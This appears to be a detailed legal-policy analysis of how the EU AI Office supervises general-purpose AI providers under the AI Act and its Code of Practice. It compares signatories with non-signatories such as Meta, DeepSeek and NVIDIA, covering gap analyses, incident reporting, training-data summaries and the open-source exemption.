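The European Commission used these words to describe the AI Office's general approach in paragraph 102 of the Guidelines. The paragraph first describes "close informal cooperation" while a company is still training its model, especially a model with systemic risk. The AI Office then expects companies with such models to report proactively. If it later opens formal proceedings, it expects them to keep cooperating, for example through "structured dialogues". "Staged" probably refers to this progression from informal cooperation to formal powers, though the Guidelines do not define it.

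Proportionality mostly takes the form of allowances for certain companies. Small and medium-sized signatories can write less detailed Model Reports. Under paragraph 113, the Commission gives particular consideration to companies that had no model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025, so the company in the example might get extra help.

All of this is also open to non-signatories. Paragraph 102 covers proactive reporting "as part of alternative means" of compliance as well, and Meta, a non-signatory, can contact the AI Office during training just as Google, a signatory, can. But a signatory has already agreed what it will send and when, while a non-signatory has to work that out with the AI Office or guess.

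Informal cooperation makes sense before release, when a company can still fix a problem easily. It also suits a regulator that cannot require a company to wait for approval. But informal talks usually leave little public record. Outsiders may never learn that a company delayed a model or strengthened its safeguards after a call from the AI Office, or that the AI Office had doubts and did not pursue them.

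### The good-faith year

Signatories had some leeway at the start. In its questions and answers on the final Code, the European Commission said that during the first year the AI Office would treat companies that did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing as acting in good faith, and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission was more cautious in its separate questions and answers on signing. It said the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such a company to have broken its commitments, and it made no promise about the Act. Its example was the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6, which a company can hardly put in place within three weeks of the Code's publication.

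Critics saw this as favouring signatories. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a note from the Irish law firm William Fry, warned of a potential "two-tier system" in which signatories would have a year's shield from regulatory scrutiny even if they did not comply, while companies that refused to sign faced "immediate legal risk". Chambers' *Introduction*, a legal guide to the Code, similarly says that signatories, unlike non-signatories, get a one-year grace period from fines and other consequences.

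The charge is mostly wrong about fines. In paragraph 115, the European Commission acknowledged that it could not take "any enforcement actions" during the first year, because its powers began only on 2 August 2026. Until then, it could not fine Mistral AI, a signatory, or Meta, a non-signatory. William Fry also wrongly gave the end of the grace period as 2 August 2025, the date the duties began. This error makes the risk to non-signatories look much more immediate than it was.

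The Commission also offered help to companies outside the Code, inviting all providers that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office and explain how and when they would comply (paragraphs 112 and 113). It planned to fine companies that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026 (paragraph 115), which suggests that it did not intend to penalize anyone retroactively for the first year.

A narrower version of the charge is true. Signatories received more goodwill than non-signatories, although both had the same exposure to fines. The legal duties applied throughout that year, but only signatories had a promise that the AI Office would not hold their shortcomings against them. The European Commission also offered close collaboration "in particular" to companies that adhered to the Code, so that they could keep releasing models in the EU without delay. That access could be valuable to a company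 about to launch a model.

The leeway has largely run out. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The questions and answers on signing give no end date for the good-faith treatment, so a company that signs today might try to claim it. But the AI Office justified the treatment by the Code's recent publication, and the Code is now almost a year and a half old.

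### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a standing forum where it meets with signatories. It announced the Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission says the Taskforce's purpose is "a coherent application of the Code". A document called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules and list of members.

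*EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reported that signatories may join the Taskforce but don't have to, and that most have joined. Members can comment on guidance documents, discuss new research and technical developments, hear about the AI Office's expectations, and gather views from outside experts. Their comments do not replace the AI Office's public consultations. The Taskforce has to meet only once a year, but it held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, less than six months after its announcement.

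That fourth meeting, two weeks before enforcement began, covered questions that the Code's text leaves open to interpretation. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained how companies can use data on a model's real-world use to assess systemic risk, and what signatories have to tell rightsholders about their web crawlers.

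The AI Office told signatories to use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. These clauses, which appear in some safety frameworks, let a company go further with a model's capabilities if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little risk when a similar one is already available.

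The AI Office evidently accepts marginal-risk clauses within limits, though a strict reading of the Code might have ruled them out. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it makes no exception for a competitor's behaviour. The companies in the meeting could ask where the limits lie. CADE does not report what would count as exceptional.

Companies that have not signed the Code miss these discussions and the chance to comment early on guidance. The AI Office has committed to registering the meetings and publishing high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality, so outsiders can learn which topics came up. But a non-signatory comparing its own measures with the Code's has to work from the published text, without having discussed with the AI Office what parts of it mean in practice, as signatories have.

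Rightsholders, researchers and civil society groups are not members either. The AI Office has good reason to want a forum like this, since it can answer a question once instead of answering each company separately. But the forum also gives the companies the Office supervises a regular opportunity to influence how it interprets the rules, and nobody with opposing interests has a permanent seat. Fuller summaries would take little effort and would reduce both this problem and the disadvantage for non-signatories.

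### How signatories document their adherence

The AI Office sees much more of a signatory's evidence than the public does. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what each company chooses to explain.

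OpenAI has explained more than the minimum. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which describes how its safety and security practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). The company kept its existing Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, as the foundation, and the newer document applies the relevant parts to the legal requirements. Other developers with existing safety policies could take the same approach to avoid running a separate system for Europe.

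On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) gave a broader account. The post lists testing before release, published reports on major models, outside experts who try to break the models' safeguards, and a public specification of how the models should behave. Several of these practices are older than the Code, whose drafters wanted it to reflect good practice, so the post offers little evidence of what OpenAI changed because it signed.

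The post is also too general for anyone to use it to check whether OpenAI adheres to the Code. OpenAI does not address each commitment or mention whether it met the reporting deadlines. It describes the Code as a framework for transparency, safety and security, and leaves out copyright, which has its own chapter. The AI Office may well have detailed answers on all of these points.

Other commitments are hard to document because companies may not know what counts as enough. Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk inside the company, is a good example. Under Measure 8.1, a company can benefit from a presumption that it has allocated responsibility properly if it meets four conditions, as appropriate for its risks:

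- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk management.
- The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the whole arrangement works.

A company can show most of this with an organisation chart, but it is much harder to establish from documents whether the chief risk officer could actually stop a profitable launch.

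The European Commission did not publish its interpretive report on Commitment 8 until 28 October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification was greatest, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Its checklist should help the AI Office as well as companies, because companies are easier to compare when they answer the same questions.

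### Supervision by self-declaration

The supervised company writes nearly every document in this reporting cycle. It runs most of the tests, chooses the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether an incident was serious. A dishonest or careless company could submit every report on time and still give the AI Office a false picture of its model.

Three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this criticism in an open letter to the European Council in November 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results.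 They also want the Commission to be ready to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and even removal of models from the market.

The Code already provides for some outside checking. Before release, both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model, and the company includes any available reports from the evaluators in its Model Report. The evaluators can send information about their access and resources directly to the AI Office. After release, the company gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

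These provisions only partly answer the criticism. The company picks the evaluators who test the model before release, although they must not depend on the company financially. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it only has to account for the added uncertainty. That exception could matter for a while, because the European Commission acknowledged in paragraph 114 that the field of outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first.

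The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on. It also sought experts' advice, through the Commission's *Call for participants*, on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, which presumably means evaluators working inside the companies. That would go much further than reading reports. The Commission can also test models itself under Article 92, so a company that exaggerates its results runs some risk of exposure.

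Companies' own reports will remain the main source of information under any realistic arrangement, because developers know their models best and the AI Office doesn't have the staff to repeat all their tests. Medicines regulators also rely heavily on manufacturers' trials, but they can inspect the trial sites and the underlying data. The AI Office needs to be able to make similar checks on at least a sample of the claims it receives. Uuk notes that the Commission has had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and where these affected the EU. The companies' routine reports may therefore not have given it a full picture.

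Compute is the harder part of the letter's demand, because outside evaluators test what a model does and have no reason to audit how much compute went into it. Under paragraph 123 of the Guidelines, a company estimates the compute itself, using any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. The exact figure hardly matters for the largest developers, since their models are far above the threshold for systemic risk. But a company close to the threshold could use a low estimate to avoid the Article 55 obligations, unless the Commission noticed and designated the model as posing systemic risk.

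## How a non-signatory must show compliance

The Code specifies what signatories must send the AI Office and when. Non-signatories have little guidance beyond paragraph 95 of the Guidelines, three sentences in which the European Commission explains what it expects of providers that do not adhere to the Code. Because the paragraph refers to adherence rather than signing, it could presumably also apply to a signatory that neglects its commitments.

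### The steps in paragraph 95

A non-signatory has to show that it meets its duties "via other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission also expects it to explain how those measures meet the duties, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. Throughout the model's life, the company may receive more requests for information and for access to the model than a signatory would.

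Only part of this is law:

| What the Commission expects | Where the expectation comes from |
|---|---|
| Show compliance by alternative adequate means | The Act (Articles 53(4) and 55(2)), which is binding |
| Report the measures to the AI Office | The Guidelines, though the Act implies it, because the Commission has to assess the measures |
| Explain how the measures meet each duty | The Guidelines, though a company can hardly "demonstrate" compliance without some explanation |
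| Use a gap analysis | The Guidelines only, as an example |
| Answer more requests | The Act gives the Commission these powers over every provider; the Guidelines add the warning that non-signatories may face more requests |

The Act requires non-signatories to demonstrate compliance. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission correctly wrote that they "must" do so. The Guidelines use the weaker phrase "are expected to".

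A company does not have to write a gap analysis if it explains its measures in some other way. It could go through Articles 53 and 55 duty by duty without mentioning the Code. Some companies may prefer this because a gap analysis is also a signed list of every point on which they fall short of the Code. The Commission must keep such documents confidential (paragraph 108), but the AI Office could still use the list to decide what to examine first.

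The report should also cover duties outside the Code, such as appointing a representative in the EU, because paragraph 95 refers to the whole of Chapter V of the Act.

Neither the Act nor the Guidelines sets a date or a format for the report. It makes sense to report by the day of release, since the duties apply from then. For models with systemic risk, the Commission expects companies to report without waiting for a request.

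A bigger problem is that nobody has to respond to the report. The Act makes the Commission responsible for assessing alternative means of compliance, but it sets no deadline and provides for no certificate. A company could report its measures, hear nothing, and learn two years later that the Commission had never considered them adequate. A signatory at least has the Commission's published opinion that the Code covers the right duties.

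### What the provider has to prove

The provider bears the burden of showing that its measures are adequate. If the evidence is unclear, the AI Office does not have to fill in what is missing or assume that the measures are adequate. But the provider only has to show that its measures meet the Act's duties, not that they are as good as the Code's.

The burden of proof shifts to the Commission if it wants to fine the company, because an authority that imposes a penalty must prove the infringement. If a company had excellent safeguards but told the AI Office nothing about them, the Commission would struggle to prove that the company had failed to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55(1). The Commission could more easily argue that the company had broken Article 55(2), which requires it to demonstrate its alternative means. No court has decided whether silence alone is enough for a fine,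 but the Act's text favours the Commission.

### The reason for the extra requests

The European Commission said the AI Office will typically need more detailed information from non-signatories, including about changes to their models, because it will have "less of an understanding" of how they comply.

For the most powerful models, this is a good reason. Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each give a model new tools that greatly increase what it can do. The signatory has to finish a new risk assessment and update its Model Report before the change goes live. The AI Office might learn of the non-signatory's change from a press release, and would then have to ask what the company had tested.

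The reason is much weaker for models without systemic risk. Signatories with such models send their documentation only on request, so the AI Office may know little more about them than about non-signatories.

A non-signatory can also remove most of the AI Office's reason for sending it extra requests by submitting the same documents as a signatory, on the same schedule. If it still received many more requests than its competitors, it could fairly object that the AI Office was penalising it for not signing.

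The first formal requests, in August 2026, are consistent with the idea that the AI Office asks less of companies it already knows well. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some providers did not receive the safety requests because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). She did not name these companies or say whether they were signatories, so a company outside the Code could have been among them.

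### A gap analysis of two measures

Suppose a company outside the Code is about to release a model with systemic risk in the EU. It has its own procedures for reporting incidents and testing models, and it wants to keep them. Two rows of its gap analysis might look like this:

| The Code's measure | The company's measure | Gap | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a first report of a serious incident within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Send a first report within 3 days, whatever the harm | One day slower for disruption of critical infrastructure, faster for everything else | Three days is not "undue delay", and a single deadline saves arguing about categories during an emergency |
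| Have independent evaluators as well as the company's own staff test the model before release | Have a separate in-house team test the model, and give the AI Office the full test logs | No outside evaluators | Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing, and recital 114 allows in-house testers |

The company has a good case on incident reports. The EU's data protection law also requires companies to report personal data breaches "without undue delay", and within 72 hours where feasible, so a three-day deadline has a precedent in EU law. It is also a week shorter than the Code's deadline for reporting a death.

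The weak point is that the company allows itself three days to report critical infrastructure incidents, when the Code allows two. The Code's limit matches the one that Article 73 of the Act sets for providers of high-risk AI systems when an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The AI Office could reasonably ask why the provider of a more powerful model should get longer. The company could easily fix this by sending a short warning within two days and the full first report on the third.

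A non-signatory would also have to count the same events as incidents as the AI Office does, including serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that reported deaths within hours but did not report the theft of a model would still have a serious gap in its reporting procedure.

A company that disclosed incidents only in a quarterly safety report would almost certainly fail to meet the Act's requirement to report them without undue delay. If it learned on 10 January that its model had helped to shut down a power grid, the AI Office would hear about it on 31 March, more than eleven weeks later. That delay would be undue because it would have nothing to do with how hard the incident was to investigate. A promise to report only after finding the root cause has a similar flaw, since the AI Office may need to warn others before then.

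The company's position on evaluation is stronger because it relies on the Act's own text. Given recital 114, the AI Office cannot reject the company's method merely because no outsider took part. But it can ask whether the in-house team is competent and free to report unfavorable results. The company's answer would be more convincing if the team reported to the board instead of to the executive in charge of the launch, and if the AI Office could rerun the tests itself.

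The best argument against the company is that Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art. If every other leading developer uses outside evaluators, and those evaluators regularly find dangers that in-house teams miss, then testing without them may no longer meet that standard. This argument is not yet decisive, because the Commission accepts that outside evaluation is still developing. It will get stronger as the field matures, so an alternative that is adequate in 2026 may not be by 2029.

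Publishing the model's scores on standard benchmarks and relying on users to report problems after release would be an inadequate alternative. Benchmarks measure how well a model does what people ask of it, so they cannot replace the adversarial testing that Article 55 expressly requires.

A non-signatory can face more scrutiny even when its alternative to the Code's measures is adequate. For example, if a company tests its model in-house instead of using outside evaluators, the AI Office has to rely on the company for information. The Office might accept that this testing meets the Act and still ask for access to the model to run its own tests.

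### Whether the Code becomes the minimum for everyone

In a gap analysis, a non-signatory has to defend only the measures that differ from the Code's. Copying the Code is therefore the easy choice, which could over time make the voluntary Code the minimum for every provider.

Some lawyers already describe it in nearly those terms. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote that, judging by the first requests, the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Read literally, that means a company could decline to sign the Code but would still have to follow its measures. The wording is Mätzler's, though, and the AI Office may have put it differently. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two William Fry lawyers, Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, argued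 in July 2025 that the Code had become a "quasi-regulatory framework", citing its copyright chapter as evidence.

The Commission would reply that the Act allows different measures and that its own suggestion of a gap analysis was only an example. This is legally correct, because the Act's reference to alternative means would be redundant if they had to match the Code measure for measure.

The Code's drafting history supports the reply. Digital Watch reports that an earlier draft asked signatories only to make reasonable efforts to avoid websites that infringe copyright, while the final version requires them to exclude such sites. The drafters also dropped a proposal that companies verify the source of copyrighted data they got from third parties. The Act did not change between drafts, so the final measures can't simply restate its requirements. They are one reasonable way to comply, which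 the drafters settled on after long negotiations.

A company's freedom to depart from the Code depends on how precise the Act is. It can depart with some confidence where the Act gives a clear answer, as on in-house testing. But for vague terms such as "undue delay", the Code has the only published figures for general-purpose models, and a company that chooses much longer deadlines will have trouble explaining why. Much of Article 55 is vague, so the Code is likely to be a practical minimum for systemic risk, though a company can still replace individual measures if it has good reasons and documents them.

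### Large developers outside the Code

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Apple and NVIDIA are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. Any reports they have sent the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can judge them only by what they publish. The best evidence concerns the public summary of training content. Every provider must publish this summary, whether or not it has signed the Code, so it shows how seriously a company takes the Act but not whether its alternatives to the Code are adequate.

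The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin tracks these summaries. A week into enforcement, it could find only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By a later update, it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance (*GPAI Training Transparency*, 2026). The start of enforcement may have prompted these three, since the Commission wrote in August to developers that had not published the form. But the lab may also have missed earlier summaries. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the EU has no register of them, and he had to extract one company's from the source code of a web app.

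NVIDIA has published the most of the five. In its summary for a small Nemotron model released in the EU in October 2025, it named its German subsidiary as its EU representative. It ticked "No" on the official template's question about whether it has signed a code with commitments to respect copyright opt-outs. It then described its own measures, which are to filter datasets using labels from rightsholders and to respect robots.txt files where their instructions legally reserve the owner's rights.

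This is an example of alternative means. The Code's Copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that obey robots.txt without that qualification, so NVIDIA has left itself more room to decide which instructions count. NVIDIA's answer does not mention paywalls or known infringing sites, but the template asks only about opt-outs, and the company may cover them in its copyright policy.

A clearer shortcoming, unrelated to the Code, is that NVIDIA left blank the field for the main websites it had crawled. AIAL found in August that no provider had named these sites. The lab later gave NVIDIA's summary for its newer Nemotron models a B for transparency, a better grade than any of the six large American signatories had received.

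DeepSeek received a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, close to the bottom of the table. It has published technical documentation for its V4 models that uses the Act's term "general-purpose AI model" (DeepSeek, 2026). Many of the headings match those in the Code's Model Documentation Form, including those on distribution and licences, intended uses and required hardware, so DeepSeek seems to have used the form without signing the Code.

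The document gives little detail on copyright. DeepSeek says it strictly complies with intellectual property law and trains on public and licensed data, but does not explain how it detects or respects opt-outs. The AI Office would need to see the measures behind this promise to comply.

The document also leaves out training compute and safety tests. If V4 does not have systemic risk, DeepSeek is probably exempt from the documentation duties because it releases the weights under a free licence, and has published more than it had to. If V4 does have systemic risk, DeepSeek loses the exemption and must comply with all of Article 55, but it would owe these details to the AI Office, not to the public.

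A rough calculation suggests that DeepSeek's larger V4 model could be close to the threshold of 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. V4 uses 49 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. DeepSeek does not give V4's total in this document, but Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3 model uses 55 billion parameters per token and would reach the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens. NVIDIA says only "more than 10 trillion" in its summary.

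The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a model has the systemic-risk duties. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, says that leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters have the full set of these duties, but the Act contains no such cutoff. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, which puts the compute for its initial training at just under half the Act's threshold.

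Much less is known about how Alibaba and Moonshot comply. AIAL found no summary from either in August, and neither appears in its later tracker. Moonshot's absence is more serious, because AIAL cites reports that the company's Kimi K3 model is comparable to the larger American ones. Stanford's researchers gave Alibaba a zero for disclosing how it acquires its training data, based mainly on Qwen3. Because Qwen3 came out before August 2025, Alibaba has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, but its newer models get no such extension. Apple does not appear in the tracker either, which may only mean that AIAL has not looked at its models.

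This evidence does not show that signatories do better on the summary. All 46 models for which AIAL considers a summary mandatory but could not find one belong to signatories, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The list omits Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the comparison unfair to signatories. Even so, signing the Code is poor evidence of compliance with a duty the Code does not cover.

The AI Office may find it harder to get answers from a company with little presence in Europe. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) found that DeepSeek's response to data protection regulators in Europe was reluctant and reactive, and an Italian ban from early 2025 was still in force a year later. The paper suggests that the duty to appoint an EU representative gives regulators leverage. The AI Act has a similar duty, but it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk, so the AI Office may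 lack that leverage over some Chinese developers.

European customers could apply some of the missing pressure, because Article 89(2) of the Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office if they believe its provider has broken the rules. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-management software, according to Huxiu.

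## Meta outside the Code and xAI inside one chapter

Of the best-known American chatbot developers, only Meta and xAI have not signed the whole Code. Meta rejected all three chapters and has since released a series of powerful models called Muse. xAI signed the longest and most demanding chapter and refused the two short ones.

### Meta's reasons for refusing

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he said the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter concerned the timing of the regulation, so it does little to support his objection to the Code.

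In the passages that PPC Land quotes, Kaplan gave no examples of the uncertainties, but some are easy to find. Signatories promise "appropriate" safeguards, for instance, and the Commission took until October 2026 to explain how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk. Meta still faces uncertainty as a non-signatory, because Article 55 is vaguer than the Code and Meta has to work out for itself what would satisfy the AI Office.

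The argument makes more sense as a worry about making commitments. A signatory gives the AI Office a long list of commitments to check, and if it breaks one, it will struggle to argue that it still complied with the Act. Meta has made no such commitments, so the AI Office can judge it only against the Act.

Kaplan's other reason is easier to test, and he was right that some of the Code's measures go beyond the Act. The clearest example is outside testing before release, since recital 114 allows a company to use its own testers. Signatories also publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports where this helps to assess or mitigate systemic risk, but Article 55 does not require companies to publish anything about their safety work. On copyright, signatories' crawlers must skip websites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and Article 53 does not mention such sites.

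Other measures only make the Act's duties more specific. The rule on robots.txt, for example, spells out how to meet the Act's requirement to respect opt-outs. The Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. The longest, 15 days, may be more generous than a regulator would otherwise accept. So "far beyond" fairly describes a few measures but not the Code as a whole.

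The Commission does not appear to have answered Kaplan measure by measure. Its general position is that the Code adds no legal obligations, and paragraph 10 of its Guidelines describes the Code's measures as ones that providers "may implement" to comply. This doesn't contradict Kaplan, because a voluntary code can go beyond what the law requires. His objection would be much more serious if the AI Office demanded outside testing from companies that had never agreed to it.

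Meta has been reluctant to accept voluntary oversight in the United States too. In June 2026 it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its most capable models, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). xAI had agreed a month earlier. Meta might therefore have declined to sign even a shorter European code.

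### Meta's own safety rules

Meta will most likely base whatever it tells the AI Office about Article 55 on its company-wide policy on severe risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The framework, now in its second version, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI. For each area, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes and how a model could help cause them. It then tests new models, typically before adding safeguards, and rates the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. The rating determines which safeguards Meta needs before it can consider a release. Once these are in place, Meta assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

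Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the first Muse model had acceptable remaining risks in all three areas when used in the Meta AI assistant. Its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the "high risk" level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and the company released the model in July.

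These reports are good evidence that Meta follows its own procedure. They would also make it hard for Meta to tell the AI Office that Muse Spark 1.1 carried no systemic risk, since its staff had rated the model as high-risk without safeguards.

The framework resembles the Code's Safety and Security chapter in outline but is looser on several points:

| Subject | The Code | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
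| Report on a new model | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Published "in a timely manner" in connection with release |
| Updates to that report | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions, and sooner after major changes | When a change materially alters the risk assessment |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | Reports of critical incidents "as appropriate" |
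| Outside testers | Required before release, with exceptions | Used where appropriate |
| Review of the framework | Every year | At least every year |

Incident reporting is the weakest point, because a policy of reporting "as appropriate" does not by itself satisfy Article 55. Meta's separate incident response programme may well contain firm deadlines for Europe, but the AI Office would need to see them.

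Meta's choice of risks is also narrower than the Commission's. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and radiological and nuclear hazards, none of which the framework's three areas cover. Meta examines wider safety questions in its report on Muse Spark, but outside the framework and its risk levels. A company can decide that a risk is negligible for its model, but Article 55 requires it to be able to show why.

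Another difference is who makes the decisions. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, oversees risk assessment and must approve releases. The director of alignment and risk carries out the assessments under his supervision. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, a different executive from the one running research or products would support and monitor the process. Meta does have an internal governance team that reviews its risk management, and its board oversees compliance. The Act doesn't prescribe an organisational structure, so Meta can defend this arrangement, but the AI Office could fairly ask what happens if the director wants to stop a release and Wang does not.

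Meta promises to publish more than the summaries that the Code requires. It says it will publish a report for every frontier release, with its test results, its reasons for releasing the model, and any signs that training has made the model's reasoning harder to follow. It can remove trade secrets from these reports, but should explain the removals where it safely can.

The framework is less specific about what Meta sends to regulators. For example, Meta plans to assess the risks of using its models inside the company and to give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate". The framework does not name the AI Office there, so the Office can't count on receiving a summary.

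### The Muse models in Europe

Meta offers at least some of its Muse models in the EU. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model reached the EU market, and the corresponding summary for Muse Image (2026) gives 7 July 2026. Both dates fall after August 2025, so neither model has a transition period. Both summaries name an Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, as the provider, which gives the AI Office a company inside the EU to deal with.

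Meta filled in most fields of the Muse Spark summary but gave little information. When asked which websites its crawlers visited most, it refers readers to its page for web developers. It gives the same reference when asked how it respects copyright opt-outs, and adds that it may update the page from time to time. Elsewhere, it says its crawlers are designed to respect "standard web protocols" but doesn't name them. Meta does disclose that it used public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with its AI.

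If Meta gave the AI Office the same answer on copyright, it would have demonstrated little. A provider using alternative means has to explain its measures, and a link to a page that can change at any time does not show how Meta treated opt-outs while training Muse Spark. The Act requires Meta to have a copyright policy but not to publish it, so the company may have a much fuller one.

Signatories' summaries are not clearly better than Meta's. AIAL gave Meta's summary for Muse Spark a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades it gave the summaries for most Claude models from Anthropic, which signed the whole Code.

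On 7 December 2026 Meta launched its Muse agent in the EU, three months after it did so in the US. The agent runs on Muse Spark and can browse the web, manage a user's email and calendar, and keep working in the background, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). It is supposed to ask for approval before sending an email or buying something.

The launch is a rare public sign of contact between Meta and the Commission. In late November, the Commission confirmed that Meta had announced the launch, but the Commission did not approve it (Schock, 2026, *Meta Muse*). This fits the AI Act, which does not require providers to get permission to release a model. The announcement may have concerned another law, such as the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms, so it does not show that Meta had been talking to the AI Office.

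No public document shows whether Meta has sent the AI Office a gap analysis or any other account of its alternative means, whether it has notified a Muse model as having systemic risk, or what the AI Office thinks of its measures. Such exchanges are normally confidential, so Meta may have done all of this, but outsiders can't tell whether it is cooperating fully or doing the minimum.

Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest model, was released on 12 October 2026 and was due to power the paid version of the agent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. On the day of the European launch, Meta had not confirmed regional subscription prices, iTouch.hu reports. If Meta sells the paid version in Europe, it will have placed Muse Wonder on the EU market, even if European developers cannot use the model directly. It will then need a training summary for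 Muse Wonder and evidence of compliance with Article 55. AIAL's tracker lists no training summary for the model, but does not mark it as missing one either, so the list may be older than the model.

### When open weights reduce Meta's duties

Meta built much of its reputation in AI on models that anyone can download, and the Act's open-source exemption covers some of them. The exemption removes the two documentation duties in Article 53 and the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, though the last of these makes no difference to Meta when the provider is its Irish company.

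The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption in paragraph 74 of the Guidelines. Open models help research and innovation, and publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes it fairly transparent. But people cannot tell from the weights what a provider trained its model on or whether it respected copyright, so the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

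Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify. The European Commission sets these conditions in paragraphs 76 to 92:

- Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model for free. The licence may require users to credit the developer or share their own versions on similar terms.
- The licence cannot limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or require very large companies to get a separate licence. Restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable if they are proportionate and do not single out particular users unfairly.
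- The provider cannot make money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on its own paid platform. Requiring personal data in return generally counts as payment too. Optional paid support is allowed.
- The weights, the architecture and adequate information on how to use the model must all be public.

The condition on very large companies is particularly relevant to Meta, whose licences for its earlier Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Under the Guidelines, a provider whose licence contains such a clause does not qualify for the exemption, however few companies the clause affects.

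Even a perfectly open licence makes no difference if the model has systemic risk. This matters because Meta has released some Muse models openly and kept others closed:

| Model | Weights | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Closed | No |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Open, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Probably |
| Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Closed | No |
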